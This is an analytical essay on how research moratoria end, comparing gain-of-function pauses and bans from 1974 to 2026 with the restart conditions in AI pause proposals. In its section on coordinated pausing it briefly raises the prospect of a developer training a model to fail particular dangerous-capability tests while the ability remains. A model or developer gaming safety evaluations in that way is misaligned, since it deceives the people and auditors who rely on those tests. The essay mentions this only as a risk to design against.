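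By September 2022 the HHS group had reviewed only three proposals, all about flu. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and then paused. The group reviewed them in 2018, and NIH accepted its recommendations and let the projects continue. Cushman reported in March 2019, in *Why The Scientific Debate Over A UW Bird Flu Study*, that a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was about to resume its bird flu experiments, more than four years after the pause began.

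The group found the third proposal acceptable with extra safety measures. NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

The group rejected none of the three, but one dangerous experiment did not take place. Exemptions restarted ten paused projects, while the new review restarted two. If those two were not among the ten, nine paused projects remain. Some of the nine may have dropped the paused experiments or run out of money, and others probably fell outside the narrower definition.

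### Secret reviews and a contested definition

HHS does not publish the names or qualifications of its review group's members, or explain how they apply the criteria. GAO said this made it impossible to judge whether the group had the right expertise. HHS officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. They also said that reviewers need confidentiality to criticise a proposal frankly, and that publishing details could expose applicants' ideas to competitors.

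These are reasonable grounds for withholding names and unpublished proposals, but weaker grounds for withholding the group's range of expertise or its general method. NIH already publishes how it selects and instructs its ordinary grant reviewers. HHS at first listed approved projects on a website, but the site was no longer active by 2025. A later GAO report found that HHS still did not always share key information about its risk reviews, although some of its officials favoured sharing more.

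The criterion for referring work to the group is also unclear. The group sees only what a funding agency refers to it, and the agency refers work "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen. HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated". An expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain.

HHS and CDC officials accepted that the wording was open to interpretation and said more clarity would help, while NIH officials called it well defined and adequate. But the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance on the question, telling staff to refer doubtful cases, which suggests that the institute had found the wording less clear than NIH officials claimed.

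A restart criterion applies only to experiments that officials have decided to halt, so the definition of the halted research matters. An NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China is a disputed example. In work published in 2016, researchers put spike proteins, which help a virus attach to cells, from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. The altered virus could infect human cells. Critics argue that the pause should have covered this work and that HHS should later have reviewed it. Others reply that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for either the pause or the framework.

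The framework also exempted the sampling and sequencing of natural viruses. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Tom Inglesby, who directed the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, called this surveillance exemption a potentially serious weakness because calling a project surveillance does not make a new virus less dangerous. The framework did not cover privately funded work either, although the board had recommended finding a way to include it.

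### The argument the pause left open

Many of the scientists who argued about this research in 2014 held much the same views in 2017. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the framework "a small step forward" because it created a formal review, but he thought such a review should reject these experiments. He said the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic and could accidentally start one. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the third criterion did not explicitly require the benefits to exceed the risks.

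Supporters replied that dangerous viruses will evolve whether or not anyone studies them. Samuel Stanley, the board's chairman, said research was needed to stay ahead of nature. Fouchier was pleased and hoped to resubmit his proposals. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, welcomed the clarity after three years of uncertainty about colleagues' work, and hoped the new review wouldn't become too bureaucratic.

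Lipsitch most sharply criticized the fourth criterion, on safer alternatives. If a researcher asks whether one particular bird flu strain could easily evolve to spread among ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal always passes. Lipsitch thought the answer was of little use anyway, because every natural strain is different. In the third HHS review, the researchers did find another method, which counts somewhat against his prediction. But one case is weak evidence, and the new method may have answered a slightly different question.

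Collins said the policy was "just a way of regularizing the process" and did not see it as a particularly significant change. That is a surprisingly modest description of the result of a 38-month pause, but it is probably accurate, since NIH had been approving selected projects all along and now had a standard procedure for doing so. The wider dispute continued, and in May 2025 the White House ordered new limits on federal funding for gain-of-function research, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes.

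It may be unfair to expect any end condition to settle this kind of argument. If funding had depended on Lipsitch and Fouchier agreeing, the pause might never have ended. The government could at least finish a new policy without their agreement.

Inglesby would have liked to see whether the framework worked before the moratorium ended, which was a weaker demand than agreement. The government could have tested it fairly easily by reviewing a few of the paused projects and publishing what it learned while the others waited. But its condition required only that it adopt a policy, so the pause ended before the new group had reviewed any proposals.

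## How other research moratoria ended

New rules ended the 2014 funding pause. Three other halts in biology had different results. Scientists who deferred some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 went back to most of them under graded safety precautions. Bird flu researchers who stopped in 2012 resumed much the same work. The US restrictions of 2025 have led to a ban on funding some of the research they halted.

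### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it as they multiplied. Some biologists worried that a laboratory strain might acquire genes from a tumour virus, escape and settle in people's intestines.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The letter asked researchers only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, so most of the field could carry on.

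Scientists were to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or until there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Requiring only one of these conditions made a large difference, because measuring the hazards could take years, while laboratories could improve their containment much sooner.

The letter also called for an international meeting. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Researchers would use physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted to defer a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

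Whether this met the letter's condition is debatable. The participants had almost no data on the hazards and estimated them partly by assuming that DNA from species closer to humans was more likely to carry something harmful to people. They had better grounds for saying containment could work, but the specially weakened bacteria did not exist yet.

The scientists at Asilomar were the first to say the work could resume. NIH used their conclusions as temporary rules and issued its own guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. A researcher who wanted to insert random pieces of primate DNA into *E. coli* could use a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria, or a P3 laboratory with the safer EK3 bacteria. Work that needed weakened bacteria had to wait until NIH approved a suitable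 strain. The guidelines also prohibited some experiments, such as inserting the genes for potent toxins or deliberately releasing modified organisms.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, did not accept that NIH could settle the matter. In July 1976 it asked for a three-month halt to work at the P3 and P4 levels and appointed a review board made up mostly of laypeople. The board concluded that the research could proceed with some extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977, seven months after asking for the halt.

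Much of the evidence on hazards came after the work had resumed. In one test, researchers fed mice *E. coli* carrying DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice, and the mice did not become infected. NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978. Because the guidelines had levels, NIH could move a type of experiment down a level as evidence came in, without reconsidering all the rules.

The guidelines have changed many times but are still in force. In August 2026 NIH published a draft replacement that would cover all laboratory research with biohazards but reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

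### The bird flu halt of 2012

In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to their work but set no real condition for ending it. They wanted time to explain the benefits of their experiments and the safety measures they used, and to let governments review their rules. Sixty days was far too short for that. In February, a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva recommended a longer halt, and NIH was still holding an international consultation in December.

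The researchers ended the halt in a letter published on 23 January 2013. Their main reasons were that the WHO had issued safety guidance for laboratories working with modified H5N1 viruses, that several governments had set conditions for the experiments, and that the work was essential for preparing for a pandemic. They argued that researchers with permission from their governments and institutions therefore had a responsibility to public health to resume it.

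Scientists in countries that had not yet decided on conditions were to keep waiting. In January 2013 this meant scientists in the United States and those doing US-funded research abroad. A Dutch laboratory could therefore restart an experiment with European money but not with an NIH grant. The wait was short, because on 21 February the US government released two documents with new policies for research on certain pathogens, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. HHS also set out seven criteria for funding experiments that might make H5N1 transmissible between mammals. Several of these criteria reappeared in HHS's 2017 framework.

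The researchers had asked governments to review their rules, and some had done so but reached different conclusions. Canada required the strictest laboratories, at biosafety level 4, while the Netherlands allowed the work at level 3 with extra precautions. The researchers did not try to resolve that disagreement in their January letter, so they were treating any government's decision as good enough.

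The researchers ended the halt on their own judgment, but on the condition that nobody restart without a government's approval. The decision did not satisfy their critics, and less than two years later the US government stopped funding much of the same research.

### The suspensions of 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025. A stricter Biden-era policy on risky pathogen research had been due to take effect the next day, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order required the White House science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, and required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was complete (White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025)).

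The phrase "at least until" sets only a minimum, and the end condition soon became more demanding. In June 2025 NIH suspended projects at least until the new policy was implemented, not just finished (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). NIH also refused to consider requests for exceptions, although the order had allowed for them. During the 2014 pause, it had exempted nearly half of the affected projects.

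In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous new outbreak. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

Researchers objected at once. ASM (2025), a society of microbiologists, wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, warning that the suspensions would hold back treatments and diagnostic tests. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, pointed out that every suspended project had already passed peer review and complied with existing biohazard rules.

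People who wanted tighter limits disliked the list too. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that it contained almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers molecular biologist who had also criticised the 2017 framework, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu met the definition, and accused NIH's virology staff of not reporting them. Ebright is a committed opponent of the research, but the list does look odd, since it mostly left out the viruses that the 2014 pause had covered.

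The new policy was not released by its deadline of 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH adviser until August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. The arguments he had heard were about how much the public would see, and whether officials could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. The delay hurt the suspended researchers most, because their suspensions continued by default.

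### What the 2026 policy prohibits

U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life
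2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
3. helping it resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as more patients than hospitals can treat. Without this requirement, the ban would cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology, because researchers often change which tissues a harmless virus infects.

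A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that *could* lead to one of the seven outcomes. The government can still fund this work after review by a single new body that serves every agency. Under the 2017 framework, HHS reviewers could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified the risks. The new body must instead ensure that the project stays out of the banned category. Researchers must submit a plan that changes their experiments accordingly, and the policy expressly forbids using the plan to do the banned work more safely.

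The boundary between the two categories is unclear. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which is clearer than the undefined "reasonably anticipated" of 2017. But the policy doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that moves a project from review to prohibition. A 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible is certainly non-trivial, but reviewers might disagree about whether it is substantial.

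The new review is more open than the old one in some ways. The government must publish the reviewers' names, which HHS had kept secret. Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, whereas HHS's reviewers saw only what agencies sent them. The new body still only makes recommendations, and the funding agency makes the final decision.

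### Whether the 40 projects can restart

The suspensions remain in place after the policy's release, until agencies have issued guidance on carrying it out and the review body exists. At that point the suspension "will be lifted", and agencies can process the flagged projects under the new rules, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance. Counting from the release of the policy, the deadlines were 26 October and 25 November 2026. (The policy is dated 20 July, which would make both about a week earlier. Its opening section also allows 180 days for what looks like the same guidance.)

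By early December, there was no clear sign that NIH had issued the gain-of-function guidance or lifted the suspension. On 13 November, it did issue guidance on a related policy about synthetic DNA orders, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed all the flagged research as paused. Huxiu reported that all 40 projects remained suspended and that NIH had since halted at least several more.

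Even when NIH lifts the suspension, the projects won't all restart. NIH suspended them in June 2025 for *meeting* the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, but in its 2026 notice it describes them as "potential" cases. The policy bans funding for projects that meet the definition, while potential cases can go to review. A project that fits neither category, as some of the antibody studies may, could presumably restart without review.

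Universities have 180 days to create their own review committees, and a potentially dangerous project can't go forward until its university has done so. The national body then aims to make its recommendation within 90 days. If everyone used all the time allowed, a project suspended in June 2025 would get its recommendation in April 2027, about 22 months later. Agencies can ask for a 30-day review in an emergency or for national security, but a tuberculosis study is unlikely to qualify.

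### Supporters and critics of the ban

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, is the policy's most prominent supporter. When Trump signed the order, Bhattacharya argued that dangerous gain-of-function research does not protect anyone from pandemics and could start one by accident. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research. In a newspaper article quoted by Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue".

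If he is right, there is little point in a restart criterion for those categories, because the expected harm of an escape would exceed any likely benefit under any laboratory standard. Gryphon Scientific's study for the 2014 pause supports this view for a few combinations of traits, such as a flu virus that is both highly transmissible and deadly. It offers much less support for a ban that covers all pathogens and applies if any one of seven outcomes is met, although the test for serious consequences should exclude many milder cases.

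Critics mostly object to the policy's breadth and vagueness. ASM (2026) called the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and warned that the ban would leave the country less prepared for infectious diseases. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, thought the policy might help bring other countries up to American standards. But he told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

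The penalties make vague wording more worrying. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of banned research, the lead researcher must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, objected that researchers can't always predict a result, which is why they do the experiment. A cautious scientist might well drop a useful project that the rules would have allowed.

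Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had found the 2017 framework too weak, was not reassured by the new policy either. He said the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The agencies' guidance will settle much of this, so his criticism seems fair, and nobody can yet say how much research the ban will stop.

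### Resumption, graded resumption or a ban

A pause can end in resumption, when people go back to the halted work much as before. It can end in graded resumption, when the precautions or the level of review depend on the risk. Or it can end in a ban. Most of these halts produced a mixture:

| Halt | Planned length | Time until new rules or a declared end | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No fixed length | 23 months | Graded resumption, with a few prohibitions |
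| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months | Resumption where governments allowed it |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Under a year | 38 months | Resumption, with extra review for the riskiest work |
| US suspensions, 2025 | 120 days for the policy | Almost 15 months, with projects still suspended | A ban, with review for borderline work |

The two US government halts were to end on almost the same condition, the adoption of a new government policy. The 2017 policy created a way to fund the most disputed experiments, while the 2026 policy prohibited funding for them. A researcher in 2014 or 2025 could not have predicted the result from the end condition alone. The views of the people writing the policy would have been a better guide, and by 2025 NIH's director openly opposed the research.

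The 1974 letter gave scientists a clearer idea of what progress would allow the work to resume, because it asked for better knowledge of the hazards or better containment. It did not guarantee that every experiment would restart, and the 1976 guidelines prohibited several. NIH later allowed its director to make exceptions, and it had a growing body of safety research to draw on.

The 2026 policy has no comparable test for lifting the ban. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years and take account of new risks and any problems in carrying it out. The office could narrow the ban then or sooner, but the policy doesn't describe any evidence that would require it to, and the ban stays if a review changes nothing.

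## What AI pause proposals say about resuming

Most well-known proposals to pause AI development include a condition for resuming it. Few of these conditions are precise enough to check, and some depend on what rival developers do rather than on whether the work has become safer.

The evidence comes from ten prominent texts dated between March 2023 and December 2026: open letters, a research paper, a draft treaty, a company's appeal, and plans by researchers and forecasters. They aren't a random sample. Half come from two organisations. Long, detailed plans are probably overrepresented too, so a typical speech or petition may well contain less about restarting.

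### The six-month letter of 2023

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s open letter* (2023), other AI research could continue, people could keep using products already on the market, and only a very small number of developers would have to stop any work.

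With only a six-month limit, the pause would end when the time ran out. But the letter also included a general test, that people should develop more powerful systems only when confident that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". This confidence had to be well justified, and stronger for systems with larger potential effects.

It isn't clear how the six-month period and the test fit together. If both apply, six months is only a minimum and the pause could last for decades. If only the six-month period applies, laboratories could have restarted in the autumn of 2023 whether or not the test had been met. The words "at least" favour the stricter reading. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who signed the letter, said that six months "is not going to be enough" to find all the solutions, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open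 letter*. No pause followed, so nobody had to choose between the two readings.

The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune pointed out, did not explain how to verify it. They did say that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies refused to stop.

### Restarting after a model fails a test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) tied both the start and the end of a pause to tests of particular models. Developers would test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and other developers would stop work on similar models.

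The developer would then contain the model, find out why it had failed, make it safer and put controls on its use. These steps are close to the post-trip review at a nuclear plant. Work could resume only when the model reached a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggested making the safety threshold stricter than the danger threshold that started the pause, with more demanding and more varied tests. In an invented example, a model triggers a pause by completing 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If the developer could restart once the model scored 49%, a small adjustment or a lucky test run would be enough to end the pause. The developer might also train the model to fail those particular tasks without removing the underlying ability. A limit of 20% on a new, wider set of tasks would help with both problems.

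They didn't propose a level for either threshold. They expected each decision to need an overall judgment of technical, social and organisational factors, and thought that whoever made it would need discretion. That brings release by condition close to release by permission, so the choice of decision-maker matters a good deal. They described four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself, under pressure from the public.
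- Developers sign an agreement and decide together, although this might break competition law.
- Developers all hire the same outside auditor, who tests their models and gives permission to restart.
- The law requires developers to pause, and a regulator decides when they can resume.

Alaga and Schuett considered the shared auditor particularly promising because it balanced what would be good for society with what developers might accept. They also expected that, without binding rules, developers whose own models hadn't failed would want to restart first.

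Collecting the evidence could itself be dangerous. To learn whether a model will seek power, for example, testers may have to try to make it do so. Alaga and Schuett compared such tests to gain-of-function research and worried about an irresponsible organisation running them.

### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, which has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would not be lifted before there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

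The ban would continue by default, because nobody could lift it until both conditions held, and even then nobody would have to. The phrase "at least until" in the 2025 US order on gain-of-function research likewise sets only a minimum. The statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether the conditions hold, or give any way to measure them. It was meant to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a short text suits that purpose better than a detailed one.

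### A draft treaty with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a non-profit whose researchers think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe in time. In November 2025, its staff published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop AI from becoming more capable while letting people keep using existing systems.

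The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor any between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. The treaty also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

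- Researchers in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- There are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A single AI project, monitored by the whole world, is proceeding with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. The "exact details remain open to debate", so negotiators would still have to turn the list into a rule.

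The alignment record is the condition that most resembles evidence, but during the halt researchers could build it only by working with existing models and new ones small enough to be legal. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in more advanced systems. A good record might therefore be as poor a guide to superintelligence as a normal pressure reading in a shut-down reactor is to what will happen after a restart.

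The treaty is firmer about who decides. It has no end date, so the halt continues unless the treaty is amended. Amendments need the consensus of an Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China, so either could block a restart. The council must also hold a review conference every three years and invite every member country.

Development could resume in part if the coalition raised the limits. The treaty's technical body can change them without a full amendment, though the council can veto the change. But a review might well tighten the limits instead. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued despite the restrictions on research, after three years a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much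 computation at the start.

A country can withdraw from the agreement with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Before leaving, it must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, so withdrawing doesn't let it resume training large models.

The treaty contains one set of definite end conditions, which apply to action against forbidden AI projects. As a last resort, a country may sabotage, seize or bomb such a project's facilities. It must state publicly what would make it stop, either when it starts or as soon as security allows. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, there is proof that the project has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or the country itself decides the threat has passed. These conditions are clearer than those suggested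 for lifting the halt, presumably because inspectors know how to check whether a data centre is still running.

### Resuming because a rival has not stopped

The conditions described so far concern safety, or at least people's confidence in it. Other proposals would let a developer resume if another developer has not paused.

Some AI pause proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and plans about advanced AI. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scenario the group calls Plan A, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. At its launch, the group explained that Plan A is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not acted.

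Plan A depends on those two governments cooperating. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Plan A co-author Eli Lifland (2026) sets out what to do if they don't. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, along the lines of either Plan A or the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. "If, and only if" the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless, development should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". The overall goal is still to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's survival until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

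The pause can therefore end under either of two conditions. Under the safety condition, development resumes because the danger has fallen. Under the China condition, it resumes just after negotiations have collapsed, when the danger has probably risen. The argument for the China condition is that if China is going to build superintelligence anyway, an American pause no longer prevents it and mainly affects who builds it first. No similar argument applies to restarting a nuclear plant, which can stay shut safely whether or not its competitors do.

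In practice, America's lead over China would limit how long a US pause could last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as writing in November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

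Suppose the United States believes it is eight months ahead of China and pauses for six while China continues at full speed. If the estimate is right, the United States has a two-month lead when the pause ends, which leaves little room to resume slowly. If the lead was really only five months, China is now a month ahead. The lead might shrink more slowly than this, however. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese companies, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing.

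Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar condition for a single company during a debate about "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), a strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander had criticised. Zvi (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the two sides differ less than it may seem.

Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving considers better, a leading company stops its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making models more capable. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't cause others to pause, the company resumes training, so it falls behind its rivals only by the length of the pause.

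The company would have to decide whether its rivals had paused in response. If one of four rivals postponed a training run and blamed a chip shortage, another announced a safety review, and the other two carried on, it would be hard to tell whether the company's pause had caused any of them to pause. The company also defines its pause to suit its own teams, which makes the pause easier to adopt but harder to compare with what a rival does. Irving himself points out that conditional pauses require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about how others will behave, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

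### Calls for the ability to pause

Two of the texts from 2026 ask for a way to pause AI development without proposing that anyone pause now.

In June, Anthropic called on AI developers to establish a way to slow down or stop if systems begin improving themselves faster than society can manage the risks, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The company warned that a slowdown by one developer could backfire if less cautious ones kept going. Irish Sun's *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high* describes a proposal for leading firms to halt together while safety measures catch up. This could become a restart criterion, but only if the firms agreed which measures had to catch up and how much progress each required.

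*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They thought the world might need "the option to buy time". Their statement has no terms for resuming, which is reasonable for a request to build tools. But a restart rule is arguably one of the tools they would need, since a company will be more willing to stop if it knows how it can start again.

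### A pause that ends when new rules begin

About a week later, Lifland and colleagues responded to this request with tentative proposals for US regulation. Their terms are the most exact in the group. The government would first order a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. It could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.

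This pause is a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. The 2014 funding pause on gain-of-function research ended on a similar condition, the adoption of a new policy. But in 2014 the government left the content of that policy open, while Lifland and colleagues describe what the new rules might require:

- Companies could have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, publishing nearly all the code and results of that research.
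- Companies could be free to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Companies could have to keep their existential risk, meaning roughly the chance that they cause human extinction or something equally permanent, below 1% per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

They recommend starting with either the shares of computing power or the nine-month rule, then switching to the limit on risk once there are enough competent assessors. All the figures are examples.

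### Five questions for seven proposals

The table applies the five questions from the first section to the proposals that recommend a pause or a ban. Plan A has no separate row because it is one of the agreements that would satisfy the negotiating goal in Lifland's advice.

| Proposal | What must be true? | What evidence? | Who decides? | What if nobody acts? | Can work resume in part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
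| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | At least six months have passed, and people are confident about effects and risks | Well-justified confidence | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Unclear | Most AI work never stops |
| Alaga and Schuett | The model reaches a safety threshold | Harder and more varied tests | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Pause continues | Yes, some developers may restart first |
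| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified | Not specified | Ban continues | Only superintelligence is off limits |
| Scher and colleagues | Suggested: proven alignment research, expert agreement, controls on misuse, one monitored project | Years of successful research | The Executive Council, by consensus | Halt continues | Yes, if the limits rise |
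| Lifland and colleagues | New rules are in force | Use of computing power, age of models or estimated risk | The US government, with outside auditors | Pause continues | Yes, within the new limits |
| Lifland | High confidence in safety, or talks have failed and China is racing | For China, signs of its intentions | By implication, the US government | Pause continues | Yes, "as slowly as possible" |
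| Irving | Other developers have not paused | Ambiguous signs from rivals | The company | Training resumes if rivals do nothing | Smaller experiments may never stop |

All seven of these proposals give restart conditions, so the claim that AI pause proposals rarely specify them is wrong for these seven if it means that they give none. *Pacing the Frontier*, which is not one of the seven, gives none, and this supports the claim if the paper counts as a pause proposal.

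The claim is much closer to the truth if "specify" means giving a condition that an outsider could check. Anyone could check whether the 2023 letter's six months had passed, but not whether its test of confidence had been met. Apart from that letter, only Lifland and colleagues attach numbers to their terms. Alaga and Schuett describe a threshold but leave its level to further research, and Scher and colleagues leave the details to negotiators. Of the columns in the table, the proposals are weakest on evidence. They are stronger on who decides, since most name or at least imply a decision-maker.

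The proposals also have fairly good defaults. Under most of them, the pause continues until somebody acts, so the people who want to resume have to make the case. Irving's version is an exception, because the pause ends if rivals simply carry on as before.

### What an official would have to measure

The 2025 statement is the vaguest of the seven. Some years after a ban begins, an official might have to decide whether the statement's two conditions hold.

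To find a "broad scientific consensus", the official must choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how much agreement is enough. If a survey found that 85% of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, but only 55% of those who specialise in safety agreed, the result would depend on which group counted as the relevant scientists. The statement also requires agreement that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, so the scientists would need to know who was going to develop it and how. Many might believe that a careful project could succeed but doubt that the leading company was careful.

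Existing surveys are hard to read this way. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023 that asked researchers at top AI conferences about AI able to outperform humans at every task. Of those who answered, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The official would have to decide how far the 38% had to fall. Even zero might not be enough, because a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 9% would not be counted but would hardly think such AI safe.

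"Strong public buy-in" doesn't specify which public. If 70% of Americans and 40% of Indians supported lifting the ban, two honest officials with the same data could easily reach opposite decisions. Petitions wouldn't help much, because they show very little about the views of people who don't sign. The 71,000 signatures on the statement show that many people care, but the same number on a petition to lift the ban wouldn't establish broad support.

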